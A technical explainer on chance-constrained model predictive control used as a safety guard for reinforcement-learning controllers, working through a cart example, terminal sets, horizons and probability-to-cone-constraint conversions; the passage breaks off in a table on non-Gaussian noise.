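# Chance-constrained model predictive control as a safety guard for reinforcement learning

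## What the guard does and what it is built from

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to control a machine by trying actions, receiving a score for each, and shifting towards those that score well. A guard is software placed between that program and the machine. It checks each proposed action before the machine carries it out, and corrects any that would lead to a forbidden state. One family of guards uses model predictive control (MPC), which plans a few steps ahead with a model of the machine. These guards accept only plans that keep the probability of breaking a limit below a stated figure, a requirement called a chance constraint. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control* (Pfrommer, Gautam and colleagues, 2021) presents the central design in this family, the "safety guide", which is built for machines whose motion follows known linear equations.

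A guard is needed because an untrained program has no information about which actions are good, so its first actions are close to random and can damage hardware. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot, built from about $2,200 in parts, that is designed to survive this kind of learning. During development its feet wore down, several printed parts cracked, and one leg broke in the middle of a learning run. The team cut the initial phase of purely random actions from 5,000 steps to 2,000 (about four minutes) for one of its two learning algorithms, partly because such actions could damage the robot. The damage was manageable because the leg took less than ten minutes to repair and joint limits keep the legs from hitting the body or each other, but a drone that tips over in flight can crash.

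Training in simulation avoids the damage, but the results carry over only if the simulator is accurate. When Lupu and colleagues moved simulator-trained controllers onto the real robot, all of them walked in the right direction, but the best one in simulation ranked sixth on hardware. Pfrommer and colleagues note that the reward may also be unknown in advance, which makes it impossible to simulate. The problem remains open, and *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) begins by calling exploration safety "a major concern".

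### The learner

For example, suppose the system is a cart on a straight track. Its state is its position and speed, and its action is an acceleration, chosen ten times a second. The reward is a number that scores each step, and might be higher when the cart is near a target. A policy is a rule that turns a state into an action, and the guard checks the actions that the base policy proposes.

The base policy here outputs a Gaussian distribution over accelerations, with a mean and a spread that both depend on the state, and the controller draws the action from that distribution. The spread produces exploration. The cart sometimes accelerates a little more or less than the mean, and the rewards show which was better.

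Policy gradient methods use those rewards to train the policy, which is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. They adjust θ to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The method runs the current policy for a batch of episodes. For each action, it adds up the discounted reward that came afterwards and multiplies this total by the gradient of the action's log-probability. It then moves θ in the direction of the sum of these products, which makes actions that preceded high totals more probable.

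The calculation uses only the rewards and the policy's own probabilities. Much of its appeal is that it needs no model of the cart, but without a model, nothing in it refers to the end of the track. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists the safety guarantees of model-free methods like this one as "none intrinsic". A designer can subtract reward for every crash, which encourages safer behaviour, but this penalty enters the calculation only after a crash has happened.

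### The planner

MPC plans with a model of the system, which in the safety guide is sₜ₊₁ = A sₜ + B aₜ, where s is the state, a is the action, and A and B are known matrices. At each step, a solver starts from the present state and searches for a sequence of actions that minimises a cost while keeping the predicted states within the limits. The machine carries out the first action. The solver then discards the rest and plans again from the state the machine actually reached. The number of steps in the plan is the horizon, H.

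The limits define a safe set, S. For the cart, let S be every state with a position between −1 and 1 metre. A system can be inside S and still be unable to avoid leaving it. For example, a cart at 0.9 metres, moving outwards at 1 metre per second and able to brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared, needs half a metre to stop but has only ten centimetres. Schoellig and colleagues make the same point about constrained systems in general and describe invariance as the remedy. Here, an invariant set is a set of states from which some choice of actions keeps the system inside the set forever. The states from which full braking stops the cart before the end of the track form such a set. The guard requires every plan to finish in an invariant set inside S, called the terminal set S_T. A fifteen-step plan can then provide assurance beyond its last step, because a system that reaches S_T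 can stay there.

The guard uses chance constraints because each proposal is a Gaussian distribution over actions. A Gaussian's tails never end, so every proposal carries some probability, perhaps a tiny one, of an action extreme enough to break a limit. Requiring certainty would mean rejecting every proposal. The safety guide instead requires the probability of being outside S to stay below a safety tolerance ε at each planned step, and the probability of being outside S_T to stay below ε at the last step. Pfrommer and colleagues set ε to 0.01 in their experiment.

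The safety guide uses the KL divergence to measure how much a correction changes a proposal. The KL divergence is the average, over draws from one distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between that distribution's probability and another's. It is zero when the two distributions are equal. For two Gaussians with the same spread, it is half the squared distance between their means, measured in standard deviations, so moving the mean by one standard deviation gives a divergence of 0.5 and moving it by two gives 2. A given shift in acceleration therefore produces a larger divergence when the policy's proposed distribution is narrower.

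### One cycle

Suppose the cart is at −0.5 metres, moving at 1 metre per second towards the end of the track at +1 metre, and the base policy proposes a Gaussian with mean +0.5 and standard deviation 0.2. The guard searches for a plan that begins with this distribution and ends in the terminal set. Many such plans exist because the cart has 1.5 metres of track left. The divergence is therefore zero, the guard returns the proposal unchanged, and the controller draws an action from it.

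The same proposal is unsafe if the cart is at 0.4 metres, moving in the same direction at the same speed. If the cart accelerates at +0.5 for a tenth of a second and then brakes fully, it overshoots the end by about five centimetres. No later action can prevent this, so the first action has to change. Zero acceleration is the limit, because the cart then coasts for ten centimetres, brakes for fifty, and stops exactly at the end. A guard that corrects single actions would return zero. The safety guide has to return a distribution, and it cannot centre one with any spread on zero, because half the draws would be accelerations. It must therefore move the mean into braking, and it may also narrow the spread. It picks the Gaussian with the smallest KL divergence from the proposal among those that satisfy the chance constraints.

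The controller draws an action from the returned distribution, and the cart carries it out. During training, the learner records both the reward and the size of the correction. A tenth of a second later, the base policy proposes a new action from the new state, and the guard plans again. When no plan meets all the limits, the guard relaxes them at a penalty so that the solver still returns a solution.

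Only the first action in each plan is random. Pfrommer and colleagues treat the later actions as fixed values, although the base policy will keep drawing its actions from distributions. Including that uncertainty would make the guard stricter, and they want to leave the base policy as much freedom as possible. The later actions are evidence that a way to stay safe exists, and the machine need never carry them out.

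### Why the two parts fit together

MPC and reinforcement learning have nearly opposite strengths. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) rates constraint handling as "inherent" in MPC and "hard to achieve" in reinforcement learning. MPC does its heavy computing while the machine runs, whereas reinforcement learning does it beforehand. An MPC planner plans only H steps ahead, and the available computer limits H because longer plans take longer to solve. Someone must also write down the objective the planner should minimise. A learned policy, by contrast, can learn the long-run consequences of an action from experience, using only a reward signal.

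The guard addresses both weaknesses of MPC. It minimizes the distance from the base policy's proposal, so it needs no description of the task. Its short horizon matters less for safety because the terminal set accounts for safety after the horizon ends. The guard leaves reward beyond step H to the base policy.

Someone with a model good enough for a guard could hand the whole task to MPC and skip the learning, and often that is probably the right choice. Reiter and colleagues collected studies that compare MPC with reinforcement learning on the same application. MPC did better in most of the studies where the model was known, though the margins were modest (cost reductions under 4% in two studies, 16% in another). Reinforcement learning did better in some of the studies with poor models. The case for a guard is strongest where the limits are easy to write down and the goal is not. *Linear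 model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) gives the example of a reward that an engineer can only measure, and only for a whole sequence of actions. A learner can optimise such a reward directly, unlike a planner.

The guard still depends on a model. MPC's guarantees hold only for the model it plans with, so a real cart with worse brakes than the model assumes would go off the end even with the guard running.

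### Where the idea came from

Chance constraints were first developed to schedule heating oil production when demand depends on the weather, in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (Charnes, Cooper and Symonds, 1958). According to *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes, Cooper and colleagues, 1972), the first model, made for Standard Oil of New Jersey, treated nature as an opponent in a game, but this "clairvoyant malevolence" did not seem to suit the weather. The company's policy was to meet all demand, but some cold spells would make that impossible, and a few already had. The team therefore looked for a way to write a rule that would hold "almost all, but not all, the time". *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) gave the method its general form. *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*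 (Charnes and Cooper, 1963) showed that for a broad class of linear decision rules, the random quantities can be eliminated, leaving an ordinary convex problem. The safety guard relies on the same kind of conversion because it has to solve its problem at every step.

Blackmore, Ono and Williams (2011) brought the approach to vehicles in *Chance-Constrained Optimal Path Planning With Obstacles*. Their planner predicts the probability distribution of the vehicle's future position and keeps the probability of hitting an obstacle or leaving a permitted region below a threshold. Earlier planners had assumed that errors stay within fixed bounds.

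The idea of correcting another controller's actions developed separately. The 2018 scheme of Wabersich and Zeilinger takes a proposed action from any source, including a human driver, and searches for a backup path from the resulting state to a region already known to be safe. If it finds one, it allows the action; otherwise it changes the action as little as necessary. If it cannot find a new plan at a later step, it falls back on the last one that worked. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) extended the scheme to nonlinear systems, and the name "predictive safety filter" is still used. Schoellig and colleagues present it as a standard tool in the field.

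The safety guide combines the two lines of work. It takes the minimal correction and the plan that ends somewhere safe from the filters, and the probabilities from path planning. Blackmore and colleagues used probabilities to account for sensor errors, modelling errors and disturbances. Pfrommer and colleagues assume that the model is exact and nothing disturbs the machine, so the only randomness in the guide's calculation comes from sampling the base policy's action.

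The safety guide extends the filters in two ways. It corrects the policy's whole action distribution rather than a single sampled action. It also trains the base policy to need no correction, by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed and corrected distributions. Correcting the whole distribution makes this training easier, because the distance measures how unsafe the policy's behaviour is in a given state, whichever action is sampled.

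Without such a penalty, the reward gives the base policy little incentive to improve. The machine carries out the guard's corrected actions and is rewarded for those, so a policy that keeps steering toward the edge of the track loses almost no reward. The result can be chattering, in which the guard repeatedly corrects a policy that keeps pushing toward the limit. The guard also has to run whenever the machine does, which is a burden on a small onboard computer. Pfrommer and colleagues argue that a policy trained to the optimum of their objective can operate without the guard.

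Pfrommer and colleagues claim novelty relative to safety filters. SAILR, a method that Wagener, Boots and Cheng published earlier in 2021, also intervenes during training and aims for a policy that is safe by the end, although Pfrommer and colleagues point out that it occasionally broke the safety limits along the way.

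## Defining the safe states, the final safe region and the planning horizon

To build a guard, a designer must supply a safe set S, a terminal set S_T and a horizon H. Together with the model, these determine which proposals the guard corrects.

### Writing the limits as inequalities

Engineers must write every limit for the safety guide as a linear inequality in the state s. For the cart, with position p and speed v, "stay left of the wall at 1 metre" becomes 1·p + 0·v ≤ 1. With several limits, they stack the coefficients into a matrix F and the bounds into a column y, and write Fs ≤ y. Each row restricts the state to one side of a flat boundary. The set S of states that satisfy every row is a polyhedron.

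Pfrommer and colleagues tested their guide on a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that moves in a vertical plane. Its state consists of its horizontal position, height and tilt, and the rate at which each changes. S has only three rows, which keep the height at 0.05 or more and the tilt between −0.45 and 0.45 radians. An episode ends when the drone touches the ground or tilts beyond 0.5 radians, so the rows leave a small margin before failure.

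This format rules out some limits because a polyhedron is convex, meaning that every state on the straight line between two safe states is also safe. A stretch of track has this property, but a room with a pillar in the middle does not, because the pillar can lie between two safe positions. Flat pieces can approximate curved convex limits, but Houska, Müller and Villanueva (2024) note in *Polyhedral Control Design* that the number of pieces generally grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

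### States that are already lost

From here on, the example cart can accelerate or brake at up to 2 metres per second squared, twice the previous limit, and the track has only one wall, at 1 metre. The state updates every tenth of a second according to p′ = p + 0.1v and v′ = v + 0.1a, with |a| ≤ 2. The safe set is S = {p ≤ 1}.

Full braking removes 0.2 metres per second at each step. A cart moving at 1 metre per second therefore covers 0.10 + 0.08 + 0.06 + 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.30 metres before it stops. At p = 0.75, with 25 centimetres left, such a cart is inside S but already lost. (The usual formula for stopping distance, v²/(2·2), gives exactly 25 centimetres. The extra five arise because the model moves the cart at its old speed for a whole step before the braking counts. Braking limits should come from the same update rule that the planner uses.)

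*Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) defines an inevitable collision state, a term from robotics, as one from which every feasible path eventually passes through a forbidden state. A single feasible path that never enters a forbidden state is enough to show that its starting state is not an inevitable collision state.

The terminal set rules out plans that end in a lost state. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a plan that meets every constraint but ends at high speed, close to an obstacle just beyond the horizon. The same can happen to the cart if it starts at 0.61 metres, moving at 0.9 metres per second, and a three-step plan accelerates at +2 and then brakes fully. The plan ends at 0.90 metres, inside S, but the cart is still moving at 0.7 metres per second and needs another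 16 centimetres to stop.

### One terminal set, three horizons

The simplest terminal set for the cart contains the states in which it is at rest or moving away from the wall: S_T = {p ≤ 1, v ≤ 0}. This set is invariant, since a cart inside it can choose zero acceleration forever and never get closer to the wall. (Requiring a speed of exactly zero would not work for the safety guide, because a Gaussian speed equals zero with probability zero.)

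For now, each proposal is a single acceleration rather than a distribution. The cart is again at 0.61 metres, moving at 0.9 metres per second. The table shows the plan with the largest acceptable first action for H = 6 and for H = 5, and the hardest possible braking for H = 3. Every action after the first is −2.

| Step | H = 6, first action +1 | H = 5, first action −1 | H = 3, first action −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
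| 0 | 0.61 m, 0.9 m/s | 0.61 m, 0.9 m/s | 0.61 m, 0.9 m/s |
| 1 | 0.70 m, 1.0 m/s | 0.70 m, 0.8 m/s | 0.70 m, 0.7 m/s |
| 2 | 0.80 m, 0.8 m/s | 0.78 m, 0.6 m/s | 0.77 m, 0.5 m/s |
| 3 | 0.88 m, 0.6 m/s | 0.84 m, 0.4 m/s | 0.82 m, 0.3 m/s: outside S_T |
| 4 | 0.94 m, 0.4 m/s | 0.88 m, 0.2 m/s | |
| 5 | 0.98 m, 0.2 m/s | 0.90 m, 0.0 m/s: inside S_T | |
| 6 | 1.00 m, 0.0 m/s: inside S_T | | |

With H = 6, five braking steps follow the first action and can remove 1.0 metre per second. The first action may therefore raise the speed to at most 1.0 metre per second, which gives a ≤ 1. The wall happens to impose the same limit, because the cart's final position under full braking is 0.95 + 0.05a, which reaches 1 metre at a = 1.

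With H = 5, only four braking steps remain, so the speed after the first action can be at most 0.8. The guard accepts only a ≤ −1, and the cart stops ten centimetres short of the wall. With H = 3 the guard accepts nothing, because three steps of full braking leave the cart moving at 0.3 metres per second. (H = 4 also fails, by 0.1 metres per second.)

The short horizons limit the cart's speed. After any action the guard approves, the cart's speed is at most 0.2 × (H − 1) metres per second, wherever it is on the track. With H = 3, the limit would be 0.4 metres per second even with a kilometre of clear track ahead.

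### Whether the guard waits until danger is inevitable

Pfrommer and colleagues write in their conclusion that the guide modifies a proposal "only if it inevitably leads towards an unsafe region of the state space". This is too narrow, because a guard whose horizon is too short can also modify a proposal that leaves room to stop safely. If the base policy proposes zero acceleration in the cart example, the cart would coast to 0.70 metres and could then brake to a stop at 0.95, so an unsafe state is not inevitable. A guard with H = 6 leaves the proposal unchanged, but a guard with H = 5 changes it to −1. A guard with H = 3 finds no plan, although full braking would stop the cart at 0.86 metres.

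The guard intervenes when it finds no safe plan of length H that starts with the proposed action and ends in S_T. If the model is exact, every action that makes a crash unavoidable fails this test. Many harmless actions also fail it. For this state, the test at H = 6 rejects exactly the actions that make a crash unavoidable, because any acceleration above 1 takes the cart past the wall whatever it does next. A longer horizon would not change which actions are rejected.

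"Inevitably" fits even less well when the proposal is a distribution. If the base policy proposes a mean of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, about 16% of draws exceed 1. The other 84% are fine, but the guide still has to correct the proposal because 16% is far above a tolerance of 1%. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* words this better, saying that its filter intervenes "only if we cannot guarantee safety" at the chosen probability.

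This matters during training because the safety guide penalizes the base policy for each correction. With H = 5, the policy would be penalized for coasting in a state where coasting is safe, and would probably learn to drive more slowly than it needs to in order to avoid the wall.

### Building a larger terminal set

A longer horizon or a larger terminal set can avoid needless corrections. A larger terminal set lets a plan end while the cart is still moving, as long as it can still stop. For linear systems, recursive algorithms can find such sets by either shrinking a large set or expanding a small one.

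Working from the outside, the algorithm starts with S and keeps only the states from which some action leads back into the set. It then repeats this on the smaller set. For the cart, each pass adds one inequality:

- p + 0.1v ≤ 1 (the cart must be left of the wall after one step)
- p + 0.2v ≤ 1.02 (after two steps, with braking)
- p + 0.3v ≤ 1.06 (after three)
- in general, p + 0.1kv ≤ 1 + 0.01k(k − 1) at pass k.

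The sets shrink towards the largest invariant set, but Fiacchini and Alamir (2017), in *Computing control invariant sets is easy*, point out that the intermediate sets are not invariant and that the recursion may never finish. Both problems occur with the cart. After one pass, the set still contains the state at 0.9 metres and 1 metre per second, from which the cart is past the wall two steps later. The recursion also never finishes, because pass k always removes some states with speeds above 0.2 × (k − 1). With a speed limit of 1 metre per second added to S, the recursion finishes after five passes.

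To work from the inside, the algorithm starts with a small invariant set and adds the states that can reach it in one step, then in two, and so on. Each set it produces is invariant, so the designer can stop once the set is big enough, which is why *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* (2016) calls it an "anytime algorithm". Two passes from {p ≤ 1, v ≤ 0} give a terminal set that allows speeds up to 0.4 metres per second, subject to the first two inequalities above and p ≤ 1.

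The planner does the same thing while the machine runs. *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (2025) notes that the states that can reach an invariant set within the horizon form a larger invariant set. For the cart, passes made in advance and steps planned online are therefore interchangeable. Two passes with H = 4 allow the same first actions as no passes with H = 6. With five passes, the guard would need only H = 1.

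The cart has only two state variables, and the passes become much harder to compute with more variables. Each pass adds two sets by adding every point of one to every point of the other. Houska and colleagues report that this is NP-hard in general and that exact computation becomes demanding after very few steps. The difficulty comes partly from the number of corners. A box in 20 dimensions has 40 faces but about a million corners, so methods that list corners are impractical. Fiacchini and Alamir avoid constructing the sum and instead use linear programs to check whether one set lies inside another. For a system with 20 state variables and 10 inputs, they approximated the largest invariant set in under two seconds, looking 15 steps ahead.

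Another option is to fix a simple controller in advance and find the starting states from which it keeps the system within the limits forever. Pluymers, Rossiter and colleagues do this in *The Efficient Computation of Polyhedral Invariant Sets for Linear Systems* (2005) for a linear feedback law, which sets the action to a fixed weighted sum of the state variables. Their algorithm takes one inequality at a time and works out the condition the state must meet one step earlier for that inequality to hold. A linear program then checks whether the existing inequalities already imply this condition. If they don't, the algorithm adds it to the list, and it stops when it reaches the end of the list. They tested it on a system much like the cart, with some uncertainty in the model. Writing out every condition would have taken 24,570 inequalities, but 30 were enough, and the computation took about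 14 seconds on a desktop computer of the time. Because the set depends on the chosen feedback law, it leaves out states from which harder braking could still keep the system within the limits.

### The quadrotor's braking curve

Pfrommer and colleagues derived the terminal set for their quadrotor from physics instead of a recursion. The set keeps the position bounds of S and, at each position, limits speed to the highest value that the controls can bring to zero before the drone reaches the end of the allowed interval. If the maximum deceleration is b and the remaining distance is d, that speed is √(2bd). For tilt, the torque limit and inertia in the experiment give b = 2 radians per second squared. A drone 0.1 radians from the tilt limit may therefore rotate towards it at up to about 0.63 radians per second. A drone at the opposite limit has 0.9 radians of room and may rotate at up to about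 1.9 radians per second.

The square-root limit is not linear, so Pfrommer and colleagues approximated the region under the curve from inside with a polytope (a bounded polyhedron). A straight line between two points on the curve runs below it, so replacing the curve with such lines only removes states from the set. Lines that touch the curve from above would admit some states from which the system cannot stop in time. They also moved the tilt limits slightly inwards.

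The curve makes a large difference because the horizon is short. Fifteen steps of 0.02 seconds cover 0.3 seconds, and in that time full torque changes the rotation rate by at most 0.6 radians per second. If every plan had to end at rest, the guide would have to correct any faster rotation towards a limit, even when the limit was still far away.

Anyone copying this method should also check that the polytope is invariant, which is not guaranteed even though it lies inside the true curve and every state under that curve can stop in time. A drone that starts at a corner of the polytope and brakes fully follows the curve, which bulges outside the straight edge. The drone stays safe, but it can leave the terminal set S_T, which violates the assumption that S_T is invariant. For linear systems, the polytope is invariant if each corner has a permitted action that leads back inside, a test that Houska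 and colleagues trace to work by Gutman and Cwikel in the 1980s.

### Choosing the horizon

A reasonable horizon H for the cart is the number of steps it needs to brake from the highest speed the task requires, plus one for the proposed action. At a top speed of 1 metre per second, this gives H = 6. Planning twenty times a second instead of ten would roughly double H, since each step would remove half as much speed.

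Each extra step in the planning horizon adds an action, a predicted state and another copy of the limits to the problem that the solver must finish before the next action is due. A larger terminal set avoids this extra computation but takes more design work. Schoellig and colleagues describe predictive safety filters as a way to move work from the design stage to run time, with a small, simple terminal set and planning that enlarges the region the filter can certify. A designer can instead compute nearly the whole safe region on a grid beforehand, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

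Experiments on other predictive controllers support the same conclusion. *A Unified Framework for Robust Data-Driven Model Predictive Control with Terminal Ingredients* (2026) finds that letting plans end anywhere in a set, rather than at a single point, helps most when the horizon is short. *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (2022) compares two filters with a horizon of 10, and the one that certified more states also made milder changes to unsafe actions. Wabersich and Zeilinger note that a larger terminal set typically enlarges the set of states with a valid plan, and their filter can grow its terminal set from plans it has already computed.

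For a first design, a region around a stable resting state is probably the easiest terminal set to justify, with H as long as the computer allows. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) says that engineers commonly omit the terminal set where it is hard to construct while the machine runs, and that MPC often works very well without one. However, omitting it can make the guard approve unsafe actions when the horizon is too short. At 0.61 metres, a three-step guard with a terminal set rejects even full braking, while the same guard without one approves an acceleration of +2 that puts the cart six centimetres past the wall. *Safety on the Fly* (2024) found the same kind of error in a simulated Segway whose filter checked safety over a limited time. A 5-second horizon overestimated the safe region and led to unsafe runs, while 10 seconds was close to correct and 30 seconds brought no visible improvement.

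## Turning a permitted probability of failure into a constraint a solver can use

A requirement such as "leave the safe set with probability at most 1%" has to be converted into inequalities in the variables being optimized before a solver can use it. For the safety guide, these variables are the mean and spread of the first action and the values of the later ones. Pfrommer and colleagues use an algebraic conversion, which is exact for a single inequality and a Gaussian action. They decided against estimating the probability by simulation because a small tolerance would require too many samples and the resulting problem would not be convex.

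### From a random action to a random state

The first action is a₀ = μ₀ + Σ̄₀z, where μ₀ is the mean, z is a list of independent standard Gaussian numbers (one for each input), and Σ̄₀ is a matrix that scales them. The covariance of the action is therefore Σ̄₀Σ̄₀ᵀ. The cart has one input, so Σ̄₀ is the standard deviation σ.

The first action changes the next state by Ba₀. Each later step multiplies that change by A, so the first action contributes A^(t−1)Ba₀ to the state at step t. The later actions are fixed, so they shift the mean without adding spread. The state at step t is therefore Gaussian, with mean μₜ and scaling matrix Σ̄ₜ = A^(t−1)BΣ̄₀, which is linear in Σ̄₀.

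For the cart, A^(t−1)B has the entries 0.01(t − 1) for position and 0.1 for speed. Adding 1 m/s² to the first action makes the cart 0.1 m/s faster for the rest of the plan and puts it 5 centimetres further along after six steps. The standard deviation is 0.05σ for the final position and 0.1σ for the final speed.

The time index is worth checking before coding this from the paper. Pfrommer and colleagues print Σ̄ₜ = AᵗBΣ̄₀, which is actually the spread at step t + 1. At t = 0 their formula gives a spread to the present state, which is known exactly, and their range of t stops one step short of the terminal constraint. For the cart, this overstates the spread of the final position by a fifth and makes the guard stricter than necessary. In a system where deviations die out over time, it would understate the spread and make the guard too lenient. The error may be only a misprint that isn't in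 their code.

### From a random state to a cone

Take one row of the safe set, uᵀs ≤ v. The quantity uᵀs is a weighted sum of Gaussian numbers, so it is a single Gaussian number with mean uᵀμ and standard deviation ‖Σ̄ᵀu‖, where the bars denote the length of a vector. It exceeds v with probability at most δ when v lies enough standard deviations above the mean:

Pr[uᵀs > v] ≤ δ exactly when v − uᵀμ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) ‖Σ̄ᵀu‖.

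Φ⁻¹ is the quantile function of the standard Gaussian. For δ = 0.01 it gives 2.326, so the mean has to stay 2.326 standard deviations inside the limit. (The printed version leaves out the transpose on Σ̄, and without it the matrix sizes do not match.)

The left side is linear in the solver's variables, and the right side is a constant times the length of a vector that is also linear in them. Optimisers call this a second-order cone constraint, because the points whose height is at least their distance from a vertical axis form a cone. The cone is convex, and standard solvers handle such constraints well. *Exploiting Differential Flatness for Efficient Learning-based Model Predictive Control* (Farger, Hall and Schoellig, 2026) tests a controller with a cone-constrained safety filter on a real quadrotor. In simulation, the controller tracked about as well as a nonlinear predictive controller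 with a learned model and ran several times faster.

The constraint is convex only if the tolerance δ is at most one half and the solver optimizes over the scaling matrix Σ̄₀ rather than the covariance itself. A larger δ would make the multiplier negative. Optimizing over the covariance would require keeping the standard deviation, which is the square root of a variance, below a linear expression, and such a constraint does not define a convex region.

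In the example, the cart is at 0.61 metres and moving at 0.9 metres per second, with H = 6. If it brakes fully after the first action, its final speed has mean −0.1 + 0.1μ₀ and standard deviation 0.1σ. The requirement that this speed be at most zero becomes μ₀ + kσ ≤ 1, where k is the multiplier. A proposal with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.2 fails at k = 2.326, because the left side is 1.27. The guard could lower the mean to about 0.53, lower the standard deviation to about 0.09, or reduce both by less.

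### Several limits at once

Most safe sets have several rows, and the tolerance ε applies to the probability of violating at least one of them. Computing that probability requires integrating a Gaussian over a polyhedron, and the integral generally has no simple formula. Boole's inequality avoids the integral by bounding the probability of violating at least one row by the sum of the probabilities of violating each. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore allow each of the r rows a risk of ε/r, which makes the multiplier Φ⁻¹(1 − ε/r).

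This wastes some of the permitted risk when rows tend to fail together. The cart's terminal set has two rows, p ≤ 1 and v ≤ 0, and in the state above both fail exactly when the first acceleration exceeds 1. With ε = 0.01, each row gets 0.5% and the multiplier rises to 2.576, although 2.326 would be enough. If the first acceleration has a standard deviation of 0.2, the guard caps its mean at 0.485, although 0.535 would meet the 1% limit. The true risk at the lower cap is 0.5%, half of what the designer allowed.

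The loss grows slowly with the number of rows, because the tails of a Gaussian are so thin. At ε = 0.01 the multiplier is 3.09 for ten rows and 3.72 for a hundred. There is no loss at all if no two rows can fail together, as with the quadrotor's limits on tilting left and right. (*Chance Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear Systems* (2023) gives the condition as independence, but independent events do sometimes happen together, so the bound is then slightly loose.)

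*Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) points out that a joint constraint is equivalent to a single constraint on whichever row is worst. For the cart, this removes the waste because both rows reduce to a ≤ 1. But in general, the largest of several Gaussian quantities is not Gaussian, so the conversion above doesn't apply.

Another remedy is to give the rows unequal shares of the risk. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) compares this "risk allocation" to dividing a limited resource, and credits the idea to Ono and Williams in 2008. Unequal shares don't help in the cart's present state, because both rows impose the same limit and a larger share for one means a smaller share for the other. If the cart starts ten centimetres further back, the position row fails only for accelerations above 3. That row then needs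 almost none of the risk, so the speed row can have nearly the whole 1%, and the multiplier falls back to about 2.33.

Letting the shares vary is difficult because the multiplier then becomes a variable too, and its product with the spread, which is also a variable, is not convex. Marques Barbosa and Löfberg (2026), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, study a related problem in which disturbances arrive at every step and the spread depends on how later actions respond to them. Their solver picks one of 125 precomputed response rules while it divides the risk, and they replace the functions of Φ⁻¹ with close approximations that keep the relaxed problem convex. For a simulated vehicle with a ten-step plan, the mean solution time was 0.31 seconds for the fastest of their three versions and 0.73 for the slowest. With one obstacle,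 these times rose to 0.35 and 9.2 seconds. Choosing the response rule takes some of that time, but the cart needs an answer within 0.1 seconds and the quadrotor within 0.02, so fixed shares are probably the better choice for a guard.

Another way to cap the loss takes little computation. All the randomness in the guide's plan comes from z, which has one entry per input. Choose a radius ρ such that z has length at most ρ with probability 1 − ε, and use ρ as the multiplier in every row. Every z within that radius then satisfies every row, however many there are. At ε = 0.01, ρ is 2.576 for one input and 3.03 for two. According to *An analytical safe approximation to joint chance-constrained programming with additive Gaussian noises* (2019), methods of this kind are in general more conservative than Boole's inequality. This holds for the three rows of the quadrotor's safe set, where Boole's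 inequality gives 2.71. But for a two-input system with nine or more rows, the radius gives the smaller multiplier, and a terminal polytope can easily have that many rows.

### Risk per step and risk per episode

The guide applies ε to each planned step separately. Boole's inequality then bounds the probability of failure over the whole plan only by Hε, which is 15% for the quadrotor's fifteen steps. But Pfrommer and colleagues assume in their safety argument that a sampled action leads to an unsafe state with probability ε. This is correct for the cart, where a failure at any step means that the same acceleration was too high. With two inputs, the separate constraints do not guarantee this probability, because different draws could break different limits at different steps. Using the radius ρ at every step does guarantee it, because the same z applies throughout the plan.

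Each cycle brings a new random draw, so the risk also accumulates over time. Pfrommer and colleagues guarantee that the expected number of unsafe states over T training steps is at most εT. With ε = 0.01, that allows up to an average of 2.5 unsafe states in a 250-step episode and 10,000 in a million steps. If every step carried the full 1% risk, independently of the others, about 92% of 250-step episodes would include a failure (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92).

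Their simulated quadrotor had no failures in a million training steps, probably partly because it was often far from its limits, where the risk is much smaller than ε. They credit the buffer between the guard's limits and the true ones. A draw that crossed the guard's limit was not yet a crash, and the next correction could bring the drone back. The lack of failures is therefore better evidence for the buffer than for the choice of ε.

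A designer who wants at most a 1% chance of failure per episode can divide that 1% by the number of steps. For 250 steps, this allows a failure probability of 0.01/250, or 4 × 10⁻⁵, per step. The multiplier for a single row is then about 3.94, and the cap on the cart's mean acceleration falls from 0.53 to 0.21.

Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, object that this approach ignores how failures at successive steps are related, and that it makes the per-step limits nearly hard constraints on long missions. The required probability does approach 1 quickly, but for Gaussian noise the required distance grows slowly. A million-step mission with a 1% limit needs a multiplier of only 5.6.

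Wang and Gros instead constrain the probability of completing the rest of the mission safely. For each new plan, this probability must be at least a set fraction of what the previous plan would have from the current state. Multiplying these fractions together with the initial probability gives the guarantee for the whole mission. An unlucky disturbance can still leave the system in a state with a lower chance of success, so the guarantee holds on average over missions. The method also requires every plan to reach the end of the mission, so a guard that plans 15 steps of a 250-step episode cannot use it without modification. Wang and Gros leave shorter horizons to future work.

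### When the noise is not Gaussian

The Gaussian assumption is exact for the randomness in the safety guide, because the controller's software samples it from a Gaussian. The software could also check each sample and redraw any that leads to danger, but the published guide does not do this. Wind, worn motors and sensor errors may not be Gaussian, in which case the multiplier Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) can be too small.

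Suppose the controller commands a fixed first acceleration, but the motor adds a random error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2. The commanded value must then be below the limit of 1 by at least 0.2 times a multiplier, which depends on what the designer assumes about the error.

| Assumption about the error | Multiplier for 1% risk | Multiplier for 0.004% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2.33 | 3.94 |
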